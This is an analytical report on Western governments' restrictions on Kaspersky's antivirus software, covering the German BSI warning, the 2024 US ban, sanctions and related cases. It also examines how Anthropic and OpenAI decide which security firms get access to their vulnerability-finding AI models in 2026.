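The chamber of commerce in the Austrian state of Tyrol also commissioned a comparison of security vendors. Kaspersky met or exceeded the industry benchmark on 57 of 60 criteria, the best result of any vendor in the study. The criteria included security advisories, audit results and the handling of reported flaws. Kaspersky seems to be more open about these matters than most competitors, though few of them have had as strong a reason to be. A company can do well on all of these criteria and still receive a secret order from the FSB. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce found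 that the safeguards Kaspersky had proposed to it were inadequate.

### Britain, Lithuania and the Netherlands

In early December 2017, two months after the press reports about the stolen NSA files, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments, as a precaution, not to use Russian antivirus products on systems where Russian access would threaten national security. It saw "no compelling case at present to extend that advice" to the wider public.

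This distinction was sensible on the available evidence. Russian intelligence has good reason to target a ministry with secrets, which can easily buy another product, but little reason to care about most households. Some businesses were more cautious than the advice required. Barclays, whose free offer of Kaspersky's software had reached more than 2 million customers, stopped offering it to new ones at about the same time.

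Lithuania banned the software from sensitive computers later that month. On 14 May 2018, the day before Kaspersky announced its move to Switzerland, the Dutch government said it would phase out the company's antivirus software and advised companies that protect vital services to do the same. It too called this a precaution. The Dutch decision went further than the British one because it included private companies, but it did not cover ordinary customers.

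### "Confirmed as malicious"

The European Parliament made a much stronger claim on 13 June 2018, when it approved a non-binding resolution calling on the EU's institutions to review their software and ban programs "confirmed as malicious, such as Kaspersky Lab". The resolution came from a report on cyber defence by Urmas Paet, an Estonian member, and passed by 476 votes to 151. Members voted on the whole report, so the majority does not show how many of them agreed with the words about Kaspersky. The company said the passage was based on untrue statements and temporarily suspended its joint work against cybercrime in Europe.

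In March 2019 Gerolf Annemans, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission what evidence the Parliament had relied on. He cited reports that Germany, France and Belgium had found none. The Commission replied on 12 April that it was "not in possession of any evidence regarding potential issues" with Kaspersky's products and had not commissioned any reports.

The Commission's answer makes the word "confirmed" very hard to defend. It is weaker evidence that Kaspersky was safe, because the Commission had not investigated the question and does not necessarily see what national intelligence services know. A government that had received the Israeli material, for example, might have kept it from the Commission. Access to different secret intelligence could explain some of the disagreement in Europe, but most of the decisions also make sense as different judgements about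 how much risk to accept and for whom.

### Germany's warning

Germany gave much broader advice than Britain or the Netherlands, but only after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 15 March 2022 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised everyone to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. Two days later Italy announced that it would curb Russian antivirus products in the public sector, fearing that Moscow could hijack them to attack important websites.

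BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) argues that customers have to trust the vendor and its ability to act independently, because the software has deep access and a permanent, encrypted connection to the vendor that customers cannot inspect. BSI thought that the war and Russian threats against the EU, NATO and Germany created a considerable risk of a successful cyberattack, and that a Russian vendor might take part willingly, under compulsion or because it had been infiltrated.

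The BSI did not cite any flaw in the product, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the agency had issued its advice without proof of a concrete threat. On the day the advice was issued, Kaspersky objected that the decision was political and not based on a technical assessment of its products (Kaspersky (2022)). But a technical assessment could not have shown whether Russia could force the company to act against its customers, which was the BSI's main question.

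Events in Russia gave the agency good reason to worry. In the days after the invasion, more than 10,000 employees of Russian technology companies, including some from Kaspersky, signed a petition against the war. The organisers stopped collecting signatures on 4 March because new laws made it unsafe to publish the names. Refusing a wartime order from the FSB would have been far more dangerous for employees than signing a petition.

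The warning was advice, not a ban. The BSI thought government bodies, critical infrastructure and important companies were most at risk, and that private users were probably the least likely targets but could suffer collateral damage. It urged organisations to assess their own situation and plan any change carefully, since switching off antivirus software without a replacement could leave them defenceless. In its FAQ, the BSI summarised this as "Ablösen statt Abschalten" ("replace, don't switch off").

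### The German courts

On 21 March 2022, Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order against the warning. The court refused on 1 April, and the higher administrative court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April. According to the court's press release, translated in BornCity's *OLG court ruling*, the judges found the warning proportionate. They said it was not politically motivated and was meant only to reduce the risk of attacks.

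The company then complained to Germany's constitutional court, which on 2 June refused to hear the case. Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) explains that Kaspersky first had to bring a full case in the ordinary administrative courts. The Cologne court had examined the matter only summarily, and the main question was still undecided. A proper ruling also depended on facts about the software's security that a lower court would have to establish.

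Kaspersky said the decision strengthened its legal position, which is a generous reading because the constitutional court left open whether the warning was lawful. The company could have tried to prove the warning unlawful by bringing a full case, which might also have produced the best public examination of its security measures.

### How the BSI reached its decision

Later in 2022 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* obtained almost 370 pages of the agency's files through a freedom of information request. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* summarises the broadcaster's account. Barely a week after the invasion, BSI staff began discussing what to do about Russian antivirus products. Kaspersky then wrote to request the agency's support, because customers were asking whether its products were safe. Arne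 Schönbohm, the BSI's president, told his staff not to answer.

The officials worried that Kaspersky's headquarters were in Moscow and that the Russian state could blackmail employees or their families. They thought the danger might be imminent because nobody could be sure that the company still controlled its own software. They had to weigh these concerns against the transparency centres and the move to Switzerland. The interior ministry, which supervises the BSI, became closely involved and probably pushed for the warning.

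On 14 March the BSI sent Kaspersky a draft and gave it three hours to respond. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*, the email went to two shared mailboxes and nobody replied in time. Kaspersky says the agency also ignored its invitations to tests and audits.

Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who read the files for the journalists, concluded that the BSI had settled on the result first and then looked for arguments. The law requires the agency to work from scientific and technical findings. Kipker thought a warning against Russian products in general would have been better than making an example of Kaspersky. Günter Born, who writes BornCity, replied that such a decision was bound to be partly political, and asked what people would have said if the BSI had kept quiet and an attack had followed.

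Kipker's criticism of the procedure is convincing. The BSI had been considering the matter for about two weeks but gave Kaspersky three hours to respond, which is far too short for a company to answer a warning that could ruin its business in Germany. The poor procedure does not make the agency's reasons wrong, however, because its argument about Russian pressure on staff in Moscow would have been just as strong after a longer discussion. The files also did not surprise Kaspersky, because the company says it had studied them for the urgent court proceedings, which it lost.

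According to B2B Cyber Security, Schönbohm thought later in 2022 that Kaspersky was no longer independent, since the Russian government could take control of the company or force it to spy on Western customers. This went further than the warning, which said that Kaspersky *could* come under such pressure.

### The effect on sales

Kaspersky very probably lost many German customers because of the BSI's warning, but the published figures are poor. The constitutional court noted that the company's estimates of lost sales differed considerably, without explanation, from those it had given the lower courts for the same date. Kaspersky also said that its sales had already fallen when the war began, before the warning, and that it had made up for this with marketing. It did not say how well marketing worked after the warning, so it is hard to separate the warning's effect from that of the war.

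In a January 2026 email, Michels estimated the damage to Kaspersky and its partner companies in the high hundreds of millions. That is similar in scale to the group's worldwide revenue for 2025, though the estimate covers almost four years and several companies. Michels gave no breakdown and warned the BSI in the same email that it was provoking a claim for damages, so the company had a reason to choose a high estimate.

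### The dispute in 2026

A new version of the BSI's governing law gave Kaspersky a better argument for having the warning removed. Section 13 now requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. On 15 January 2026 the company demanded that the BSI remove its warning at once, and on 26 January it set a deadline of 29 January. It also sent its complaint to members of the German parliament's interior committee.

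Michels quotes minutes of a BSI leadership meeting on 8 December 2025. One head of division said that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason and the agency should keep it because the facts had not changed. The vice-president agreed and said the grounds for a warning still existed. According to Michels, the division responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the agency's lawyers had pointed out the risk of losing in court.

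The worry about raising doubts is a bad reason to keep a warning, because the legal question is whether the danger persists. The vice-president addressed that question, but the quoted passage gives no detail. Kaspersky chose the quotations, and the rest of the minutes might contain a fuller discussion. If Michels is right about the proposal to remove the warning, the BSI's experts were divided.

Kaspersky's main argument is that no incident involving its software has confirmed the BSI's fears in almost four years. The lack of incidents is fairly good evidence that Russia has not used the software for widespread sabotage, which victims would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against spying on a few chosen targets. Russia might also be saving sabotage for a direct conflict with NATO, because customers everywhere would probably remove the software after the first attack.

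Michels also says that several organisations suffered cyberattacks, mostly ransomware, after the warning led them to switch to other products. This does not show that the warning weakened German security, because organisations that kept Kaspersky may have suffered just as many attacks. Michels gives no figures for either group.

Spain has reached a different view of the same products. According to Michels, Spain's national cryptology centre has included two of Kaspersky's business products in its catalogue at the "high" security level. The two agencies may not disagree about the software, because a product can pass demanding technical tests and still come from a company that the Russian government can pressure, which is the BSI's concern.

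In February 2026 the BSI told the German technology news site heise online that it was keeping the warning and that its reasons had not changed. It is still the only public product warning the agency has issued. Henri Schmidt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, said that no company in Russia could operate independently of Putin's regime. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026) said the company was threatening to sue, but a Kaspersky spokesperson told heise online that it was only reserving the right. The company had been able to bring a full case for four years, but the court in Cologne knew of none.

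Meanwhile, Kaspersky has registered with the BSI under NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity. Telecompaper's *Kaspersky Labs registers with German BSI for NIS2 compliance* reports that it registered as a "very important entity", a category with strict security and reporting duties. The law required the company to register, so its registration does not mean the BSI approves of its products.

Kaspersky is also trying to change the law. Its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2026), proposes that the BSI warn only about flaws that a patch can fix and remove every warning after six months. The agency could then still warn about a bug in Kaspersky's software, but not about the danger that the FSB might force the company to misuse it, because no patch can remove that danger.

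## The 2024 US sales ban and what followed

In June 2024 the United States banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the country and from updating the copies Americans already had. Germany had only advised people to stop using the software. The published reasons for the ban, Russian law and the power of antivirus software, were largely the same as in 2017. But in the same week, a US export-control committee accused three Kaspersky companies of cooperating with Russian intelligence, without publishing its evidence.

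### From referral to ban

The ban rests on a 2019 executive order that lets the Department of Commerce block dealings in foreign information technology. The order applies to a supplier if a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or merely has jurisdiction over it, and the department's rules name Russia as an adversary. The department must also find that the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety, but it does not have to find that the supplier has done anything wrong. Kaspersky was the first company the department banned in this way, according to *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the announcement by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled the case.

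The Department of Justice asked for a review on 25 August 2021, six months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion may well have influenced the result, but it did not start the case. On 25 May 2022 the Department of Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky for information. The company apparently did not know about the review until then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

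Officials met the company in July and September 2022. On 5 October 2023, after consulting other agencies, the department gave Kaspersky an Initial Determination that proposed a ban and explained the reasons. Kaspersky briefed officials on its response in December, submitted a written response with proposed safeguards on 3 January 2024, and answered further questions on 12 January. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the Final Determination on 14 June, and the department announced it on 20 June.

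Kaspersky complained in its 2017 lawsuit that the government gave it no chance to respond before acting. This time it had three months to answer a written case. But outsiders cannot follow the whole argument, because the department withheld the appendix containing its detailed reply to Kaspersky to protect confidential business information.

While the review was under way in March 2022, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, added Kaspersky's security products and services to its list of equipment and services that threaten national security. Telecoms companies may not spend the commission's subsidies on anything on that list, but other Americans could still buy the software.

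### Why Commerce refused the safeguards

The Department of Commerce began by setting aside the quality of Kaspersky's products, reasoning that even if they made individual customers safer, they would not necessarily make the country safer. That reasoning is sound, since a program can block criminals' viruses for years and still do great damage if a hostile government uses it once in a crisis. But it also meant that Kaspersky could not help its case by citing its detection rates or the iPhone flaws it had reported to Apple.

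Kaspersky's American subsidiary was a Massachusetts corporation, and a Swiss subsidiary sold licences to Americans through the company's website. The department still found that Russia could direct the company, because the rights to the software, much of the staff and Eugene Kaspersky were in Russia.

Kaspersky offered to change how it ran and staffed its US business. The Commerce Department replied that this would do little unless the US business also cut its ties with the rest of the company. Employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have "logical access", meaning that they could reach the systems over a network. Managers in Massachusetts could not stop an engineer in Moscow from using that access if the FSB ordered it.

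This reply suggests that a complete separation might have been more acceptable. An independent American company would have needed its own code, engineers and servers. It would also have lost the steady supply of malware samples from customers around the world, which is much of what makes an antivirus vendor useful.

Kaspersky said that its staff in Russia could not see customer data attributable to a specific person. The department answered that managers could change the company's internal policies at will and that engineers could get around them by building weaknesses into the software. It also pointed to the licence agreement for an Android app, which describes a feature that locates a lost phone and can operate its camera. This is weak evidence of bad intent, because such anti-theft features are common. But it does show that Kaspersky already has the technology to operate some customers'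 cameras remotely, so it would not have to develop this capability if the FSB asked for it.

The department found that none of the technical safeguards Kaspersky offered for customer data was "completely effective", even in combination. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every vendor, since no security measure is completely effective. The department's better objection was that the engineers who designed the software, mostly outside the United States, could leave flaws in the source code. An inspector who found such a flaw would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate or an honest mistake.

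The department's remaining worry was sabotage. Kaspersky said it had several safeguards to keep malicious code out of its products. The department replied that Russia might not need malicious code. Kaspersky knows which programs run on its customers' computers, and its researchers are often among the first to discover flaws in those programs. An employee could tell Russian hackers about a new flaw and give them a list of computers that had it. The hackers could then break in without tampering with Kaspersky's product.

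This is the strongest new argument in the decision, because inspecting source code or updates would not reveal such a leak. Kaspersky reported the iPhone and Chrome flaws to Apple and Google, but until a flaw it discovers is fixed, the company always knows something that very few others do. The argument applies to any vendor with both telemetry and a good research team, but in Kaspersky's case the government that could demand the information is Russia's.

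Kaspersky proposed further measures against sabotage, and the department rejected them for much the same reasons. The department added that the measures would not stop the company from deliberately withholding new signatures.

Finally, the department was concerned about Kaspersky's code in other companies' products, including "white-labelled" products, which are Kaspersky's software under another company's brand. The Final Determination treats this as worsening the risk to data, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement lists it as a separate risk. This concern explains why the ban covers resale and integration, since a ban on only Kaspersky-branded products would have missed some of the copies that customers were least likely to notice.

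### How much of the evidence was new

The public part of the decision does not describe any incident in which Russia used Kaspersky's software against an American customer. The Department of Commerce cites the 2020 US charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as an example of Russian hacking. It relies on Peter Maggs's 2017 report for Russian law, and on Kaspersky's website and a 2015 company white paper for information about KSN. It says it also reviewed Kaspersky's answers to its subpoenas and unclassified information from other agencies. The published case does not use the Israeli screenshots that officials had described to newspapers in 2017.

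Kaspersky argued that this was not enough factual basis for a ban. The department answered that the company had offered no new material information. That would be a poor answer in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove its case, but under the executive order the only question is risk. The most useful addition to the public evidence from this process is probably that Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to help the FSB. The company had told customers that it was "not obliged" to cooperate, but it did not argue this when it had a formal opportunity and could lose the US market.

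### Export controls and sanctions

The department announced export controls on Kaspersky on the same day as the sales ban. The controls restrict what others can supply to Kaspersky, rather than what Kaspersky can supply to Americans. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), officials added AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group in Russia, and Kaspersky Labs Limited in Britain, to the Entity List. Anyone sending these companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

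Officials listed the three companies for their "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities" in support of Russia's cyber intelligence aims. This accusation of actual cooperation is much more serious than anything in the Final Determination, which based the sales ban on what Russia could make the companies do. But the notice contains no names, dates or examples.

The US government can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee drawn from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. It does not have to invite public comment first.

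The officials presumably had some evidence of cooperation, but outsiders cannot judge how good that evidence was or even what kind of cooperation they meant. They could have meant that Kaspersky gave Russian intelligence its customers' secrets, or something much milder, such as the work against denial-of-service attacks that Eugene Kaspersky described in his 2009 emails.

On 21 June the US Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's executives and senior managers. They included the chief operating officer, the chief technology officer, the chief legal officer, and the heads of human resources and corporate communications, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*. The sanctions froze any property they had in the United States and generally barred Americans from doing business with them.

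The Treasury sanctioned the twelve Kaspersky executives on the legal ground that they worked in Russia's technology sector, as do many people who have nothing to do with espionage. It repeated the accusation that Kaspersky companies had cooperated with Russian intelligence, but did not accuse any of the twelve individually of doing so.

The Treasury said it had not sanctioned Kaspersky, its parent or subsidiary companies, or its chief executive. It did not explain why, but US sanctions automatically extend to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. If Eugene Kaspersky is the majority owner, as the Department of Commerce says, sanctioning him would have blocked the company as well. Banks and suppliers outside the United States would then have had a strong reason to stop dealing with it, and customers there might have lost their protection with little warning.

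Kaspersky (2024) called the sanctions "unjustified and baseless" and said that neither the company nor its management team had "any ties to any government". In 2017 it had denied only "inappropriate" ties. The 2024 denial is hard to accept because the company holds licences from the FSB and had itself named the FSB among the agencies it worked with. Kaspersky also claimed, more narrowly, that none of the twelve people sanctioned had ties to Russian military or intelligence authorities, and the Treasury's announcement contains no evidence against that.

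The Treasury has since removed one of the twelve from its sanctions list. The removal doesn't necessarily mean the Treasury made a mistake in 2024, since a person may leave the list after changing jobs, for example. It is also very weak evidence about espionage, which was not the ground for the sanctions.

### The move to UltraAV

American customers had about 100 days to find another product. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with them for the banned software and services. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates or operate KSN on Americans' computers. Other companies could also no longer resell its software in the United States or build it into their products. Customers could legally keep using the software, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that they did so at their own risk.

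The ban did not cover threat intelligence, training or consulting if they were "purely informational or educational in nature", so Americans could still buy Kaspersky's reports on hacking groups. This exception makes sense because a report does not give Kaspersky access to files on the reader's computer.

Kaspersky announced that it would begin closing its US operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable, according to International Trade Insights, a blog on trade law. It arranged to move its American consumers, reportedly about a million people, to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango. In early September Kaspersky emailed customers that their protection would continue. Later that month many Windows users found that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky's software on their computers, and some thought they had a virus.

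Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection, which was a reasonable aim. Many people ignore emails from software companies, and after 29 September those customers would have had an antivirus product that no longer received updates. But the way Kaspersky carried out the move also supported one of the Department of Commerce's warnings. It had used its control over customers' computers to install another company's program, which also had deep access, and many of the owners did not realise this would happen. Other antivirus vendors could do the same, but until then the public argument about Kaspersky's power to install software had mostly been about what it could do in theory.

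### What CNA found

In August 2025 the American research organisation CNA published a study of the Russian security companies Kaspersky, Security Code and Positive Technologies. CNA argues that the Russian state does not control every hacker and security company in the country, and could not direct them all even if it wanted to. There is plenty of competition and private enterprise among them. But the state can coerce any one of them at a particular time, and it also obtains their help through contracts and other incentives.

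These companies' services range from firewalls and threat reports to finding software flaws and building exploits for attacks. CNA points out that some of this happens everywhere, since other governments also buy firewalls from private companies. Russia stands out because the state may force a company to help, or may use its services against dissidents or another country's civilian infrastructure.

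Security Code has the best-documented state ties of the three. Its customers include the FSB, the interior ministry and the Federal Protective Service, which guards Russia's leaders. It appears to sell them mainly defensive products. The evidence about Positive Technologies is more worrying. The US government and press reports have identified it as an intelligence contractor that takes apart Western hacking tools and turns software flaws into exploits. It also runs Russia's largest security conference, which CNA says the FSB and GRU use to recruit hackers.

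CNA's executive summary presents the claim that Kaspersky's antivirus software took classified information as an allegation, and adds no contract or technical evidence for it. CNA also concludes that some of the companies it studied, along with others, directly support Russia's offensive operations. Its description of Positive Technologies fits that conclusion far better than its description of Kaspersky does.

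The same Russian laws could compel any of the three companies to help the FSB, but their known work for the state is very different. Kaspersky's documented ties to the state are still mostly its licences, its help with criminal investigations and the project in the 2009 emails. The suspicion that it searches customers' computers for the FSB rests on unnamed officials and on government statements that give no details.

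CNA's most specific new criticism is that Kaspersky now protects a notorious "bulletproof" web host, which rents servers to cybercriminals and refuses to identify its customers, even to governments. CNA probably means Prospero, a Russian provider. Krebs on Security reported in February 2025 that Prospero's internet traffic was passing through Kaspersky's network. Kaspersky denied working with Prospero and said its network could appear on the route because it protects telecoms companies against denial-of-service attacks.

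Outsiders can easily check the report's claim about how internet traffic was routed, but the route does not show who was paying Kaspersky or whether the company knew whom it was protecting. If CNA is right, Kaspersky was helping to keep criminals online. That is a good reason to trust it less, but it would not show that the company worked for Russian intelligence.

### A former FSB officer at Kaspersky

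In July 2026 a Russian computer expert, Denis Obrezko, pleaded not guilty to hacking charges in Boston. US prosecutors accuse him of taking part in a group called Void Blizzard, which allegedly began stealing emails and other communications from European government agencies and at least 11 American companies in 2023, at the behest of the Russian government. In the indictment, prosecutors attribute the group to Yutek-NN, a company in Nizhny Novgorod where Obrezko became deputy director in 2024. Yutek has a licence from the FSB to develop, sell or acquire equipment for secretly obtaining information.

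Obrezko had been a senior specialist at Kaspersky between 2017 and 2019, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Alleged Russian cyber spy in Boston worked for Kaspersky, source, documents show*. Reuters relied on leaked salary documents and a former colleague. Prosecutors say he had spent the previous five years at the FSB. Kaspersky confirmed that someone of that name had worked there in those years and said the alleged offences could not be related to his job. Reuters could not determine exactly what the job was.

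Stefan Soesanto, a lecturer at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, called the prosecution "a vindication" for Kaspersky's critics. It does support one of their claims, that former intelligence officers worked at the company. If the prosecutors are right about Obrezko's career, he is a much clearer example than Eugene Kaspersky, though he had left by the time ODNI made that claim in 2023.

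The case does not support ODNI's more serious allegation, that such employees give customers' data to serving intelligence officers. The alleged hacking began about four years after Obrezko left. Security companies in other countries also hire former spies, partly because they know how attackers work. But Obrezko joined Kaspersky in 2017, when its links to the FSB were already threatening its US business. The company either did not know about his background, which would be poor vetting, or did not consider it a problem.

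### Bans elsewhere and record revenue

Other governments have generally focused more on their own computers than on private customers. Canada removed Kaspersky's software from government mobile devices in October 2023, but said it had no evidence that government information had been compromised. In February 2025 Australia told its federal agencies to remove the software from all their systems by 1 April because of the risk of espionage, foreign interference and sabotage. Poland has also identified Kaspersky as a potential threat, according to CNA.

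CNA reports that Kaspersky, Security Code and Positive Technologies all had their highest revenue ever in 2024, despite the restrictions. A commentary on the study in Lawfare, a US law and national security publication, concludes that close connections to Russia have "actually paid off" for these companies. That is plausible for Security Code, because Russian organisations need more protection during the war and most of its customers seem to be in Russia.

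Kaspersky sells to many other countries, and CNA credits some of its success to its transparency centres, its skilled staff and distrust of American technology since Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013. The centres have evidently helped sales, whatever their value as a security check. A company in Brazil or Malaysia might reasonably worry about American spying as much as Russian spying, and see no reason to follow the US government's advice.

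Another Lawfare article, from 2025, argues that Russia's cyber industry has escaped its share of the consequences of the war. This is only partly true of Kaspersky, which lost the American market and many customers in Germany. But if the US measures were meant only to protect American computers, they could succeed without shrinking the company elsewhere.

### Relocation and declared ownership

Kaspersky could try to distance itself from Russia by transferring its foreign subsidiaries to a holding company in a third country. It would have a good commercial reason to do so, because the 2024 export controls name its British holding company and two Russian ones, and foreign banks and suppliers tend to be wary of any business on the Entity List.

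Such a transfer would not get around the sales ban, which covers Kaspersky's affiliates, subsidiaries, parent companies and successors. It would also do little to address the concerns behind the ban, because the FSB would have just as much power over engineers who stayed in Moscow. To reduce that power, Kaspersky would have to move its engineers out of Russia, along with the rights to the code, control of the updates and probably its chief executive.

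The treatment of Acronis, which sells backup and security software, suggests that even a much more thorough move might not satisfy the US government. Its founder, Serguei Beloussov, was born in the Soviet Union, but the company is headquartered in Switzerland and has left Russia. In 2025 the United States nevertheless excluded its products from government systems.

Backup software copies much of what is on a computer, so a government has good reason to be careful about who supplies it. Officials may have known of a remaining connection between Acronis and Russia, or thought that former colleagues, relatives in Russia or old code left too much risk. Someone who knows only that Acronis was excluded cannot tell whether the decision was well founded or too cautious. The case does show that a Swiss address and a departure from Russia were not enough to satisfy the US government.

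The dispute over Oxygen Forensics is about whether the company was Russian at all. It makes software that investigators use to extract data from phones. Prosecutors have brought fraud charges over its alleged hidden Russian ownership, but the charges are unproven. If they are true, a customer could have asked who owned the company, been falsely reassured, and given a Russian-owned supplier access to sensitive evidence. Asking suppliers to declare their owners takes little effort and is worthwhile, but the suppliers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie.

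Kaspersky has never hidden its Russian origins or its founder's role, which speaks for its honesty but does not make an FSB order any easier to refuse. To judge a vendor's exposure, buyers should also ask who can approve an update, who can open a customer's file, and in which countries those people and their families live. An outside auditor could check most of the answers. A new holding company abroad would substantially reduce Kaspersky's exposure only if the staff who do this work also left Russia.

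## Who gets AI vulnerability tools in 2026, and where Kaspersky stands

AI developers now have to decide, as antivirus buyers did, whether to trust a security company that a foreign government can pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, block ordinary users from using their models for much work on software flaws, but allow it for defenders they have vetted. Applicants have to show who they are and what security work they do. Neither company's published rules mention Kaspersky, and there is no public record that Kaspersky has applied.

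### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave a small group of organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not plan to release generally. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

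Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two of the eleven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with Kaspersky. Anthropic picked the partners itself and published no rules for joining. But it listed Russia among the states behind attacks on critical infrastructure, and wrote that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A company based in Moscow was unlikely to become a partner, whatever its record.

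By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations, based in more than 15 countries, without naming either. This time Anthropic explained its choices, saying that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, might affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

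Kaspersky might qualify if the only criterion were the scale of possible damage, because its code runs with deep access on millions of customers' computers. Many of those customers would be safer if someone used a strong model to look for flaws in that code. Kaspersky might not have to do this itself, since these models can also examine a finished program without its source code.

The US government can override Anthropic's decisions about who gets its models. In mid-June it issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview), even for organisations Anthropic had approved. Two weeks later, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab, it let more than 100 trusted organisations in the United States use Mythos 5 again, the first to regain access.

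In August Anthropic began to offer more of Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users with direct access, who can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. The company therefore added Mythos 5 to its own code-scanning product and began working with security vendors to add it to theirs.

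### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened its strongest models to many more defenders through an expanded scheme with three levels of access. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can apply for each level.

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, and each can give access to at most 75 people. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and is limited to 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application for this level "in collaboration with the US government".

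An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying needs a government photo ID. A security firm seeking Red Team Access must also prove its standing. It can do so with a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a testing accreditation. It must also attest that it has background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, among other protections.

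Approval covers an organisation's own security work. A company that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate permission for each service. Its staff may run the model and deliver results they have reviewed, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. These limits matter for an antivirus vendor because its business is protecting other people's computers.

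### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme is similar. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes fewer refusals for verified defenders and a more permissive model for a smaller group. OpenAI said it was working with security vendors because they can turn a model's abilities into protection for customers. Its partners include Cisco, SentinelOne and Gen Digital. Kaspersky holds the same position in its own markets, so the argument would apply to it as well.

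In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for vulnerability research and exploit testing. The change came days after OpenAI delayed a model called Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2%. Saying that a company "has access" therefore means little unless the level is specified.

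By late November OpenAI had an even more restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. OpenAI lists identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly as the factors in its decisions, but it doesn't explain how it weighs them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
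| Identity | Photo ID; registration details for organisations | Government ID; basic company details |
| Purpose | Described security work; extra approval for serving customers | Authorised defensive work, for internal use; separate programme for partners |
| Location and ownership | No rule in the programme's own terms | No rule in the programme's own terms, but a ban on helping "sanctioned entities" |
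| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some organisations | Normal retention unless the customer has a separate arrangement |
| Monitoring | Automated flags, with human review by default | Monitoring for misuse, with few published details |
| US government role | Joint review for Specialized Access | No published role in reviewing ordinary applicants |

Neither company publishes a full list of approved organisations, the number it has refused, or its reasons. Outsiders also can't see what the US government looks for when it reviews an application with Anthropic. One security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum that they had passed the ID check but were turned away without an explanation, though Anthropic had approved them at once (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). This may have been only a technical fault, but a rejected company would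 have the same difficulty finding out whether the problem was its paperwork, its country or its reputation.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) objected in April to leaving such technology to its makers' private judgement, however well intentioned. The October rules partly address this objection by specifying what evidence a security firm needs. But the hardest decisions remain as private as before, because a developer can still refuse a fully qualified applicant without giving a reason.

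### What stands in Kaspersky's way

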